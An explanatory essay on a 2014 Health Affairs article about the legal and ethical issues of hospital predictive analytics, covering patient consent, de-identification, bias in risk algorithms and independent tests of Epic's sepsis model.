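# Cohen and Colleagues' 2014 Article on the Law and Ethics of Predictive Analytics in Health Care

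## What did the 2014 article set out to do?

*The legal and ethical concerns that arise from using complex predictive analytics*, by Cohen, Amarasingham and three colleagues, examines the legal and ethical problems of programs that use a patient's records to estimate what is likely to happen to that patient next, while there is still time to act. Such hospital software was fairly new when the nine-page article appeared in the July 2014 issue of *Health Affairs*, an American health policy journal. The article follows a program from the first data collection to its use in many hospitals, describes the difficulties at each stage and recommends ways to deal with them.

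On the first page, Cohen and colleagues give the example of a doctor whose patient has moderate organ dysfunction and could either move to intensive care or stay on the ward. The patient might benefit from the move, but beds are scarce and other patients might benefit more. Working out the patient's risk of cardiopulmonary arrest (the heart and breathing stop), or of another serious but preventable event, may take hours. Even then, the assessment may fail to separate the patients who will get into trouble from those who will not, and two doctors who assess the same patient may disagree. Cohen and colleagues then imagine a technology that accurately calculates this risk for a thousand patients and updates every estimate each second, so that the doctor can consult it before choosing whom to send. Cohen and Graver (2017) quote the example at length in *Cops, Docs, and Code*.

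No hospital had such a system. In slides for a talk on the article, Cohen, Amarasingham and colleagues label the case "hypothetical" and put the model under the heading "The Future". In the article's opening passage, the technology estimates risk and the doctor uses the estimate to decide. In the slides, the model might also determine which patients would benefit most from admission. Cohen and colleagues also write, in a sentence from the article quoted in The Incidental Economist's blog post *Health care predictive analytics*, that a model may recommend withholding a treatment from patients who are less likely to benefit and offering it to others. Benefit differs from risk and is harder to predict. A patient can be at very high risk because intensive care can do little for them, while a patient at moderate risk may benefit greatly from a bed. To estimate benefit, a developer has to compare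 what would happen to the same patient with and without the bed, but a hospital's records show only one of those outcomes.

### Three terms, and the older scores

Cohen and colleagues define predictive analytics as "the use of electronic algorithms to forecast future events in real time". A hospital can learn from studying last year's deaths, but a real-time forecast can change what staff do for a patient who is still on the ward.

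Most such models draw on the electronic health record, the digital file of a patient's diagnoses, tests, treatments and notes, and a real-time model would have little data without it. In 2014 these records had only recently become common in some parts of American medicine. Among federally qualified health centers, clinics that serve many patients on low incomes, the share with an electronic system rose from about 65 percent in 2010 to 90 percent in 2012, according to a study in the same issue, summarised in the John A. Hartford Foundation's *The Impact of Big Data on Health Care*.

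Clinical decision support is software that shows a predictive model's forecast to a clinician, as an alert or a recommendation about a particular patient. Developers can build the model into the electronic health record system, so that new test results change the forecast and the forecast sets off the alert. The 2020 review *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems* lists models that predict complications after major surgery, sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), readmission, heart failure, substance abuse and death.

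Doctors have long used scores to estimate patients' risk. APACHE II, a score for intensive care patients that dates from 1985, gives points for twelve routine measurements, such as temperature, heart rate and blood pressure, and adds more for age and chronic illness. A higher total means a higher risk of dying in hospital. SOFA, another common score, grades the state of six organ systems. Both are simple enough to work out by hand, but that simplicity limits them. Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel, in a 2016 article that Cohen and Graver quote, observed that such scores use "only a handful of variables" because people have to enter and tally them, whereas a computer model can draw on thousands. APACHE II also normally uses the worst readings from a patient's first day in intensive care, so it comes too late to help a doctor decide whether to send the patient there, as in the bed example.

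Adding variables does not necessarily make a forecast better. When an algorithm has thousands to choose from, it can fit accidental patterns in the data, and Obermeyer and Emanuel warned that developers may then greatly overestimate its accuracy. The number of variables also causes some of the legal and ethical problems. A doctor can check the arithmetic of a score with a dozen or so inputs and tell a patient roughly where it came from, but there may be no one on the ward who can do the same for a model built on thousands.

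### The authors and who paid

Three of the five authors worked for the Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation, or PCCI, a nonprofit research and development corporation in Dallas. Ruben Amarasingham was its president and chief executive and an associate professor at the University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center. Anand Shah, a physician, was its vice president of clinical services, and Bin Xie was a health services manager. They knew from experience what it takes to build a prediction model and get a hospital to use it. I. Glenn Cohen, the first author, was a professor at Harvard Law School and directed its Petrie-Flom Center, which works on health law and bioethics. Bernard Lo, an emeritus professor of medicine who had directed the medical ethics program at the University of California, San Francisco, was by then president of the Greenwall Foundation, which funds work in bioethics.

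PCCI's own program, Pieces, read the hospital's electronic records and identified, in real time, patients at high risk of getting worse. PCCI (2013) dated its first electronic risk model to 2009, at Parkland, the public hospital system in Dallas, and reported a sustained 19 percent drop in readmissions of heart failure patients there. The figure comes from the developer's own press release, in which PCCI also said that "thoughtful care coordination" went along with the software, so the drop cannot be attributed to the forecasts alone. In August 2013 Pieces went live at a hospital in Bedford, Texas, where case managers used its risk score to look after heart failure patients who were likely to return. This use was much more modest than the scenario on the article's first page, with its thousand patients and time measured in seconds. A wrong score in Bedford might have led to a patient missing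 some follow-up, whereas in the bed example it might lead to a patient losing the bed.

The Bedford installation was part of a $2 million grant from the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, a Californian charity that the co-founder of Intel and his wife set up in 2000. The same foundation had a hand in nearly everything that led to the article. In June 2013 it gave PCCI a further grant, of $172,000 according to Health Exec's *Parkland Center for Clinical Innovation receives $172K grant*, to bring together specialists in informatics, statistics, health services research, law and ethics. The announcement, PR Newswire's *Healthcare Predictive Analytics Gains Spotlight Through Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation Initiative* (2013), gives the group four tasks:

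- to make models more transparent and improve their validation
- to bring costly decision support within reach of safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor and uninsured patients
- to find new sources of data
- to consider the legal and ethical frameworks that the field needed

Amarasingham said in the PR Newswire announcement that the group mainly wanted to draw up a plan that would "unleash the field" in hospitals and clinics across the country.

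The article grew out of a meeting the group held in Washington in September 2013. "We build upon the formative conversations that began at the DC symposium," Shah said in a statement from PCCI (2014). PCCI staff co-wrote this article and two others in the July issue. One of those, Amarasingham, Patzer and colleagues' *Implementing electronic health care predictive analytics*, covers practical matters such as fitting a model into a clinic's working day, which helps to explain why the article with Cohen could keep to law and ethics.

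The whole issue was about big data, a loose term for collections of data that are very large, very varied and quick to search. Its contents ranged from analytics at the Veterans Health Administration to a Danish study of 2.65 million hospital admissions, which linked bed occupancy above 85 percent to a 9 percent rise in deaths. (The Danish study was not about prediction software, but it does suggest that the shortage in Cohen's example is serious.) The Moore Foundation gave the issue "lead support," according to *Grappling with the Big Questions About Big Data*, by the John A. Hartford Foundation, another funder. Other backers included Merck, Pfizer, IBM and the United Health Foundation. The article was behind a paywall at first. Cohen noted the irony in *Big Data, Predictive Analytics, Health Care, Law, and Ethics*, and the Moore Foundation then paid to make the article free to read.

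Most of the authors worked for PCCI, a nonprofit that developed software of the kind they were writing about, though neither Cohen nor Lo was on its staff. One foundation had paid for an installation of that software, for the meeting and for open access to the article. Readers can decide how much these facts matter when they weigh the article's recommendations on what developers may do.

### The four phases

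Cohen and colleagues divide the life cycle of a model into four phases and organize their material by phase. The slides list the questions for each one.

The first phase is acquiring data. To build the model in the bed example, a developer needs the records of a great many past patients, including those who went on to have an arrest. This raises the questions of whether each patient must give explicit consent or at least receive notice, and whether it is really possible to de-identify the records, that is, to remove or alter details so that nobody can readily tell whose they are. According to Health Populi (2014), a health policy blog that summarized the issue that month, the article's legal starting point is that HIPAA, the main federal law on the privacy of health information, allows the use of de-identified records without consent, although somebody may still re-identify them or break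 into the system that holds them. If the data leave out vulnerable groups, those groups may also miss out on care later. Cohen and colleagues recalled the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men's syphilis untreated for decades in order to observe the disease, and proposed boards through which the communities concerned could take part.

Next, developers build the model by fitting it to one set of patients, then validate it by checking its predictions on patients whose data they did not use. This step raises questions about how rigorous the check should be, who decides that it is good enough, and how much developers should disclose about the main variables and the weight of each. Developers may regard such details as valuable property, but doctors may not trust a black box, a model whose reasons for a prediction nobody can see or readily understand. The slides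 also raise the question of how patients could have a say in running the project, and cite biobanks, stores of donated blood and tissue whose managers had already had to face that question.

In the third phase, a hospital tries the model on the patients it is treating now. Because their care may change as a result, consent comes up again, and the question is whether these patients must agree to have the model used "on them" or whether notifying them when they enter the hospital is enough. Once the model feeds into decision support, doctors can be sued in new ways, and the hospital may also be liable through vicarious liability, the legal responsibility of one party for the wrongful acts of another. The slides also raise choice architecture, meaning the way a decision is presented and what happens if the clinician does nothing. In the bed example, a high score might start the transfer to intensive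 care automatically unless a doctor stopped it, or it might only display a warning. The doctor's part in the decision would differ even though the forecast was the same. Cohen and Graver also cite the article on how the Food and Drug Administration, the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, should evaluate products of this kind.

The last phase is wider dissemination. A hospital that contributed its patients' data may be unable to afford the finished product, and one idea in the slides is graduated licensing fees. A model that worked where its developers tested it may do badly elsewhere if the local routine is poorly designed, if staff take too little account of what patients want, or if nobody is checking. Another question is who is liable when a hospital uses the model for a purpose its makers never intended. Doctors would need new training, and because patients pass from one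 team to another, the doctor who receives the alert may never have met the patient. The slides stress that doctors must keep the power to override the model.

The four phases work well as a checklist, though some of the questions don't fit neatly into a single phase. Consent appears in both the first and the third. The slides place the patients' role in governance under the second phase, but according to the abstract it should begin in the earliest phases of development, and Cohen's later slides on the same scheme, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Health Care*, move governance to the first. A straight sequence from data to dissemination also suits a model that doesn't change after it is built. Many models do change, because developers can retrain them on newer patients after hospitals have begun to use them, and the questions of the first two phases then arise again. Another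 of Cohen's later talks, *AI in Medicine*, keeps the four phases and covers this "update problem" under a separate heading.

### Recommendations and method

The abstract gives two of the article's recommendations. Developers should set up governance structures that include patients and other stakeholders from the earliest phases of development. They should also be allowed to use already collected patient data without explicit consent, as long as they comply with federal rules on human subjects research and health information privacy. All five authors later co-authored a longer set of guidelines, Amarasingham, Audet and colleagues' *Consensus Statement on Electronic Health Predictive Analytics* (2016).

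The article is a policy analysis that argues from existing law, medical ethics and what was known about hospital software in 2014. Its authors tested no model, followed no patients and reported no experiment, although one index of medical literature files it under "prognostic studies", presumably because of the words in its title. The bed example shows the kind of decision they had in mind, but it is not evidence that a model could make that decision better than a doctor. Whether their recommendations are sound depends partly on their arguments and partly on facts that nobody had in 2014, such as how accurate these models would be outside the hospitals that built them.

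## Must patients agree to the use of their data and of the model?

A hospital might ask patients to let developers build a model from the records of their past care, and might separately ask patients to let doctors use a finished model in their care now. These requests often go to different people. Someone who left the hospital years ago may supply data for a score that helps decide whether a current patient gets an intensive care bed. The former patient gives up some privacy and may get nothing back, while the current patient may gain or lose a treatment. A reason that justifies using the former patient's records without asking may therefore not justify using the model in the current patient's care without asking.

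### Building a model from old records

Cohen and colleagues recommend letting developers use existing records without explicit consent, provided they follow the federal rules. This is less radical than it may sound, because those rules already let developers do a good deal without asking patients, and developers would still need a patient's permission where the rules require it.

HIPAA's privacy rule covers most health care providers, health insurers and the contractors who handle records for them. *Privacy in the Age of Medical Big Data* (Price and Cohen, 2019) explains that a hospital may use identifiable records for treatment, payment and its own operations, including quality improvement, without asking anyone. For research, it needs either the patient's authorization or a waiver from an institutional review board, a committee that reviews studies on people. If the hospital first de-identifies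 the records, it needs neither.

It can do that by removing eighteen kinds of identifier, including names, email addresses, Social Security numbers and most dates more exact than a year. Or it can have a suitable expert determine that the risk of identifying anyone is very small, in which case it may keep some of the details that the first method removes. Hannah Gold, in Machine Learning Times' *The rise of pred med* (2014), pointed out that removing identifiers also reduces a model's predictive power, and that it was unclear what "very small" meant in practice. Both problems matter for a model that forecasts cardiac arrest, since it has to learn from the timing of readings over hours.

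Research is harder to distinguish from quality improvement. HIPAA defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce generalizable knowledge. If Parkland's analysts fit a model to the hospital's own records to reduce its readmissions, that looks like quality improvement. If they do the same work to publish the model for other hospitals, it looks much more like research, although the records and the risk to privacy are the same. Price and Cohen find "fuzziness, doubt, and gamesmanship" in this distinction. They expect it to become even less clear in "learning health systems", where a hospital continually analyzes its own records and uses the results in care.

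### The case for not asking, and the case against

One argument for using old records without consent is that predictive models could benefit future patients and can't be built without a great many records. Another is that tracing a million former patients is expensive, and many will have moved or died.

The third consideration is bias, which may be the most important one for a model of cardiac arrest. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 past patients had an arrest and that 40 of the 50 died. If developers needed each patient's own consent and all 960 living patients gave it, the data would include only 10 arrests, and the estimated risk would fall from 5 percent to about 1 percent. Asking relatives for consent would recover some of the missing cases. Refusals can also distort a model. Amarasingham and colleagues give the example of a health system that offers its members cheap genomic tests. The members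 who volunteer may differ greatly from those who don't, so a model built on the volunteers' data could lead to badly wrong conclusions.

However, somebody could re-identify the records. In the 1990s Massachusetts released summaries of state employees' hospital visits without names, addresses or Social Security numbers, and Governor William Weld assured the public that the data were safe. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter rolls of Cambridge, where Weld lived, matched them to the hospital data by ZIP code, birth date and sex, and found Weld's diagnoses and prescriptions. Price and Cohen retell this story and a later one about Netflix, which released a hundred million film ratings with user numbers in place of names. Two researchers identified users by comparing the ratings with public ones on another site.

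Sweeney's demonstration came before HIPAA. A hospital that removes all eighteen identifiers now removes full birth dates and at least the last two digits of the ZIP code, so her method would probably fail on those records. The Netflix case is more worrying for hospitals because it required no conventional identifier, only an unusual pattern that also appeared elsewhere, and a long medical record contains many unusual patterns. Price and Cohen conclude that de-identification gets weaker as more datasets become available to match against, but not that it never works.

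Hackers may also break into the system that holds the data. This is a good reason for strict security but a weaker one for requiring consent, because consent lets patients decline the risk but doesn't make the data of those who agree any safer.

Patients also know little about how their records are used. Machine Learning Times reported Cohen's observation that patients sign a "highly legalistic" HIPAA form and may not realize that it has anything to do with those uses. That undermines any claim that they have tacitly agreed. It also suggests that a consent form written the same way would not help much.

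The proviso about federal rules does least to answer the objection to commercial use. MedSeek, a software company, helped a Michigan hospital system pick out well-insured people and encourage them to book tests and visits. Google obtained personal health data from hospitals and clinics in 21 states without the patients' knowledge, according to *Including Social and Behavioral Determinants in Predictive Models* (2020). *Ethical barriers to artificial intelligence in the national health service* (2020) reports that in Britain, the Royal Free NHS Trust failed to get appropriate consent when it used the data of 1.6 million patients to develop an application. *Ethical Pitfalls in AI‐Based Predictive Models in Surgery* (2025) adds that insurers might raise premiums or refuse cover by using a model meant to help surgeons.

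Price and Cohen argue that a breach of privacy can wrong these patients even if it never harms them. In their example, an organization collects the contents of your phone, looks at photographs of an embarrassing ailment, finds them worthless and deletes them. You never learn of it and nothing happens to you, yet many people would say that you have lost something you were entitled to control. If that is right, security alone cannot fully answer the objection to using records without consent.

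Price and Cohen's answer depends on who wants the data and why. They compare three users of the same de-identified records: a public health agency that tracks flu, a hospital that reviews its staffing and a drug company that develops a product. They suggest that using records without consent is easier to justify the more the contributing patients stand to benefit (reciprocity) and the smaller the risk to them is compared with the benefit (proportionality). By this test, the 2014 recommendation is well supported when a hospital studies its own records to improve care for the people it serves, but much less so when a company takes the records and sells the resulting model to hospitals those patients will never visit.

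Notifying patients is a middle course between telling them nothing and asking for their consent. Kulynych and Greely (2017), in *Clinical Genomics, Big Data, and Electronic Medical Records*, note that HIPAA permits a provider to disclose patients' genomic data for research without consent, under a data use agreement. They want providers to give patients specific notice first and, where possible, some choice. Genomic data are an extreme case, because a genome can identify its owner and reveal information about relatives, but the same approach would suit ordinary records whenever a hospital sends them to a company.

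### Using the model on a patient

Cohen and colleagues ask whether hospitals should get consent from current patients or give them notice. They favor explaining to patients what work is under way to develop and evaluate predictive analytics, and its likely benefits and risks, in a passage that Cohen and Graver quote. Cohen and Graver describe best practice in health care as "notification if not true informed consent". In their consensus statement, Amarasingham and colleagues leave open whether use of the model should be a condition of care, as with other decision support software, and what kind of notice patients should get.

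If accepting the model is a condition of care, a patient who objects has to go elsewhere, which someone with failing organs can hardly do. But a right to refuse also causes problems, at least in the intensive care example, because the model compares patients who are competing for the same beds. If one of them opts out, doctors must assess that patient by hand, which may take hours, and then compare their rough judgment with everyone else's scores. The refusal might win or lose the patient a bed, and either way it affects the others. A model that helps one patient choose between two drugs doesn't have this problem.

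Price and Cohen adapt the bed example in a way that raises both questions of consent. A company called CorazonAI has built a model from the records of millions of Americans, and the model recommends admitting a patient, Samantha, to intensive care. Samantha benefits from the records of people whom nobody asked for consent, and nobody asks her to consent to the use of the model either.

Cohen (2020), in *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence*, examined what American law requires of the doctor in such a situation. The article opens with a doctor who recommends surgery over active surveillance to a man with prostate cancer. The doctor explains the risks carefully but does not mention that the recommendation came from a machine learning system that had analyzed the man's records. Cohen asks whether the patient has given informed consent, and whether a doctor who overrules such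 a system must say so.

Cohen's reading of the case law is that doctors will generally not be liable for failing to tell patients that AI helped to form a recommendation. He reaches it partly by analogy with older disputes, over surgeons who did not reveal their inexperience, surgeons who let somebody else operate and doctors with a financial interest in the treatment. He allows for some possible exceptions:

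- the patient asks whether AI was involved
- the system is especially opaque
- it plays an outsized part in the final decision
- the hospital uses it to cut costs rather than to improve the patient's health

Even in these cases, Cohen thinks, it is uncertain that courts would require disclosure.

The law of informed consent also applies poorly to the bed example, because it concerns treatments that a doctor proposes and a patient may refuse. A patient whom the doctor leaves on the ward has no offer to refuse and may never learn that a score played any part. The model can therefore have its greatest effect on decisions that this law hardly covers. Cohen and Slottje (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Law of Informed Consent*, still find the doctrine uncertain and propose building on shared decision-making, in which doctor and patient work through the options together. This approach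 would help the man with prostate cancer more than the patient waiting for a bed.

### Disclosure laws and what patients want

State legislatures have since gone further than the courts. Since January 2025, California has required hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical condition, and to explain how to reach a human being. The requirement does not apply if a licensed provider reads and reviews the message first. The law also does not cover a risk score that only the doctor sees.

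Texas has gone further. Since September 2025, it has required practitioners to tell patients if they use AI for diagnosis, including for treatment recommendations based on a patient's record. Since January 2026, a second law has required providers to disclose the use of an AI system in a health service or treatment by the day treatment begins, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency. Both laws would probably cover the intensive care model, but they require only notice and give patients no right to refuse its use.

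In a national survey that Jodyn Platt and colleagues published in December 2024, most American respondents thought it important that their providers notify them about AI in their care. *Public perspectives on the use of different data types for prediction* (2024) notes, however, that there is little research on what the public thinks of data collection for prediction, even though some models use patients' religious affiliation and history of paying medical bills. Some patients want more than notice. Cynthia Chauhan, who spoke on *Dr. AI Will See You Now*, a Petrie-Flom Center podcast that Cohen hosts, is "not anti AI" but wants patients to help decide whether to use it.

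Hospitals might wrongly treat disclosure as the end of their duty. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, want bioethics to separate respect for a patient's choices from the duties to do good and to act justly. Telling a patient about a bad model doesn't improve the model. *Race in the Machine*, a law review article, nevertheless makes a strong case for telling patients, arguing that it is unjust to leave people of color unaware that their health is being managed by a technology that probably encodes centuries of unequal care. But patients who are told may have no better option, because the alternative to the model is a doctor's unaided judgment, which may reflect the same history.

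### Patients in governance

In The Incidental Economist in 2014, Bill Gardner called the article's proposal to give patients an early role in governance a "critical recommendation" because he thought the purpose of a predictive tool matters more than the tool itself.

Biobanks offer a precedent for seeking patients' consent to the use of their data. Patients cannot know which studies will use their records years later, just as people who give blood to a biobank cannot know which studies will use their blood. A biobank can ask for broad consent to all future research, or go back to donors for every study. De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent*, found in a national survey that Americans rejected both approaches. Respondents who found more of the research scenarios morally troubling were more likely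 to call broad consent the worst policy. The comparison with hospital records is limited because donors choose to give blood for research, whereas patients come to a hospital because they are ill.

Price and Cohen describe several arrangements between the extremes. A steering board that includes patients could decide which requests for data to grant. A charitable trust could hold the data, with trustees who owe legal duties to patients. Barbara Evans, a law professor, proposes that consenting people pool their data and set the terms themselves. Britain has tried citizens' juries. Price and Cohen think patient representatives are especially important when nobody asks patients for individual consent.

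Such a role does some things better than consent. A patient who gets a form can only say yes or no, whereas a board can reject a marketing scheme on everyone's behalf or demand that the model predict something else. How well this works depends on how many patients sit on the board, who picks them and whether they can block a project. Even a strong board cannot agree for someone who objects on principle. For old records, where the risk is low and the benefit returns to similar patients, a board with real power plus a simple way to opt out seems a fair substitute for consent. It is a poorer substitute at the bedside, where a particular patient's treatment is at stake and the patient can usually be told about the model.

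### Missing patients and costly models

Cohen and Graver cite work by Sarah Malanga and colleagues on racial minorities, immigrants and people with low incomes, who are often missing from health records because they lack insurance or cannot get care. Price and Cohen show that a model built on such data can give a missing group either too much priority or too little. If the data leave out a minority group that responds less well than others to a scarce treatment, the model will give its members more priority than they would otherwise have had, and if the group responds better, it will give them less. Protecting privacy makes the problem harder to fix, because thorough de-identification can remove the details that developers need to see who is missing.

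Patients can also be disadvantaged even when they are fully represented in the data. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers and colleagues published *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* in *Science*. They studied commercial software that selected patients for extra help with complex illnesses, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The software automatically put forward patients who scored above the 97th percentile. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients, an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8.

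The program did not use race as an input. Its developers had trained it to predict how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But the health system spent about $1,800 less per year on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program scored Black patients as healthier than they were. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A version they developed with the manufacturer, which predicted health as well as cost, reduced the bias by 84 percent.

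This fault arose because the developers chose at the start to predict cost as a stand-in for need, so neither more records from Black patients nor consent forms would have fixed it. This is perhaps the best argument for the words "earliest phases" in the 2014 recommendation. Patients who join a board at the beginning can question such a choice before the model is built, rather than complain about its results afterward.

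Later work has found another fault, in the quality of the data. Anna Zink, Obermeyer and Emma Pierson reported in 2024 that recorded family history predicted colorectal cancer less well for Black participants than for white ones, probably because the records were less accurate. There, a model that took race into account was better at identifying Black participants at high risk than one that ignored it, so leaving race out of a model does not guarantee fairness.

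Hospitals can miss out as well as patients. If a hospital that serves mostly poor patients cannot afford a model built partly from its own records, that breaks the bargain Price and Cohen use to justify collecting the data. Cohen and colleagues raise the possibility of graduated license fees, which would charge such a hospital less. *Public perspectives on the use of different data types for prediction* reports that a large majority of American acute care organizations were using predictive analytics by 2021, but we can learn little from that figure about the ones without it. A lower fee would reduce only part of the expense, since the hospital also needs people to install the model, check it on local patients and act on its alerts.

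## How should a model be tested, and how much about it disclosed?

Before a hospital lets a model influence who gets an intensive care bed, it needs to know how often the model is right. At first, the only evidence may come from the company that sells the model, so someone else may have to judge whether it is good enough. Cohen and Graver cite the 2014 article for the possibility of using an outside body. The Joint Commission, a private organization that accredits most American hospitals, could accredit models as well, or the National Quality Forum, which endorses measures of care quality, could set standards for them. Either body would have to decide what to measure, and the usual figures can be misleading.

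### The same model in two hospitals

Suppose that 20 of a hospital's 1,000 patients will have a cardiac arrest. The model has a sensitivity of 80 percent, meaning that it flags 80 percent of the patients who will have one, or 16 of the 20. Its specificity is 90 percent, meaning that it correctly passes over 90 percent of the other 980, but it wrongly flags the remaining 98. Only 16 of its 114 alerts, or 14 percent, are therefore correct.

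If a second hospital installs the model and only 5 in 1,000 of its patients will have an arrest, the model flags 4 of the 5 and about 100 of the other 995, so about 4 percent of its alerts are right. Staff there have to check about 26 patients for each arrest the model catches, compared with about 7 at the first hospital. The model's sensitivity and specificity are the same at both hospitals, but the second has fewer arrests to find and slightly more patients who can set off a false alarm.

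A single accuracy figure does not show this difference, because the model classifies about 90 percent of patients correctly in both hospitals. A useless program that never raised an alert would score higher, at 98 percent in the first hospital and 99.5 percent in the second.

Researchers more often report the area under the curve (AUC), also known as the c statistic. This is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will have the event than to a randomly chosen patient who won't. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. The AUC is more informative than accuracy, but it also doesn't account for how common the event is or the score at which a particular hospital triggers alerts.

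Whether 14 percent is good enough depends on what happens after an alert. If a nurse checks on the patient, seven visits for each arrest are probably well worth it. If the alert puts the patient in line for intensive care, 98 people who were not going to have an arrest compete for beds with 16 who were.

The example also favors the model by assuming that sensitivity and specificity are the same at every hospital. In practice they vary too, because hospitals differ in how sick their patients are, how soon they run blood tests and how they keep records. A developer's test at one hospital therefore can't show how well the model will work at another.

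### Epic's sepsis model

According to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, 56 percent of American hospitals and health systems were using Epic Systems' electronic record software in 2021. In 2018 Epic released a model that predicts sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The first large independent test of the model to attract wide attention came in 2021.

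In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Andrew Wong, Erkin Otles and colleagues reviewed 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. The model had scored each patient every 15 minutes. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalizations, about 7 percent. With the alert set at a score of 6 or higher, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalizations (18 percent) and still missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67 percent). It caught the other 843, so about 12 percent of its alerts were right. At that rate of sepsis, alerts from the imaginary model in the example above would have been right about three times as often.

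The Michigan researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given timely antibiotics. This is a stricter test than counting correct alerts, because an alert adds little when the doctor is already treating the patient.

The Michigan researchers found an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* notes that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used criteria closer to those of Medicare and the Centers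 for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores that came after a clinician had acted. The dispute resembles the one over software that predicted cost in place of need, because in both cases the definition of the outcome largely determines whether the model passes.

Another study also found that Epic's sepsis model performed poorly. In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) tested the same version in two county emergency departments in Texas and found a sensitivity of 14.7 percent. Only 7.6 percent of alerts were correct. Published AUCs for that version range from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026).

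Some of this spread is related to the patients each hospital treats. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* summarizes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. In the arithmetic above, a more common event makes each alert more likely to be right. But here the hospitals with more sepsis also had sicker patients, in whom sepsis may be hard to tell apart from their other illnesses.

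A model can also get worse in the hospital that tested it. The University of Michigan paused the sepsis alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* gives one possible reason, dataset shift, in which a model performs worse because the mix of patients has changed. But even accurate alerts can be disruptive when a hospital is short of staff.

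### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust to their own past patients before they use it. Epic said that 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the old one. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the new version on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems, each of which had adjusted it first. They set the alert in each system at the score that caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

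| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Alert score needed | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the highest AUC of the four, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. A buyer who compared only the AUCs to plan nurses' time would have ranked these two sites in the wrong order. The alert scores also differ too much for a hospital to copy its setting from another one.

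Even these percentages depend on how researchers count. The ones in the table treat a patient's whole stay as one prediction and look at the first alert. When Wong and colleagues checked whether sepsis followed each score within four hours, only 2 to 4 percent of the high scores were right. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a similar gap for Epic's model. Its AUC was 0.86 by patient and 0.62 by prediction, and the share of alerts that were right fell from 14.5 to 4 percent. Counting by stay suits a decision to put someone on a watch list, while counting by score is closer to the experience of a nurse who has to decide whether to act on an alert now.

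The 2026 study also has weaknesses. On Epic's advice, it left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, who made up 10 to 30 percent of all sepsis cases, depending on the site. The alerts were also live during the test. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the study's definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. (A model that predicts cardiac arrest could instead look worse than it is, because a correct alert looks like a false alarm if staff prevent the arrest.) A hospital can avoid both kinds of error by first recording a model's scores without showing them to anyone. The four systems couldn't do this because they were already relying on sepsis alerts for patient care. Wong and colleagues found that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the switch, which makes a large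 distortion less likely. They did not study whether the alerts saved lives.

They advise every hospital to test the model on its own patients, but many do not. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 that about 65 percent of American hospitals used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their record system. Of the hospitals that used them, 61 percent had checked accuracy on their own data and 44 percent had checked for bias. Hospitals with healthier finances were more likely to have made these checks. A later federal survey brief, covering 2024, put the share that evaluated accuracy at about four in five. These figures are self-reported, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full study to a quick review of recent alerts.

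### What should developers disclose?

One of the disclosures that Cohen and colleagues consider is a list of a model's key variables. How much doctors would learn from it depends on the kind of model. The first version of Epic's model was a form of logistic regression, which multiplies each factor by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so anyone with the weights could follow it. The second version adds together the outputs of many small decision trees, and the effect of a high heart rate may depend on a dozen other readings. A list of the main variables would give a doctor only a rough idea of why a particular patient scored 40.

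Cohen and Graver cite Jenna Burrell, who separates three sources of opacity: a company may keep its methods secret, most people can't read code, and the mathematics of a model with very many variables may not correspond to any reasoning a person could follow. Disclosure removes the secrecy and lets hired experts read the code, but it doesn't make the mathematics any easier to follow. Nicholson Price, the law professor who wrote with Cohen on privacy, uses "black-box medicine" mainly for models whose workings are too complex to understand, however much their developers disclose.

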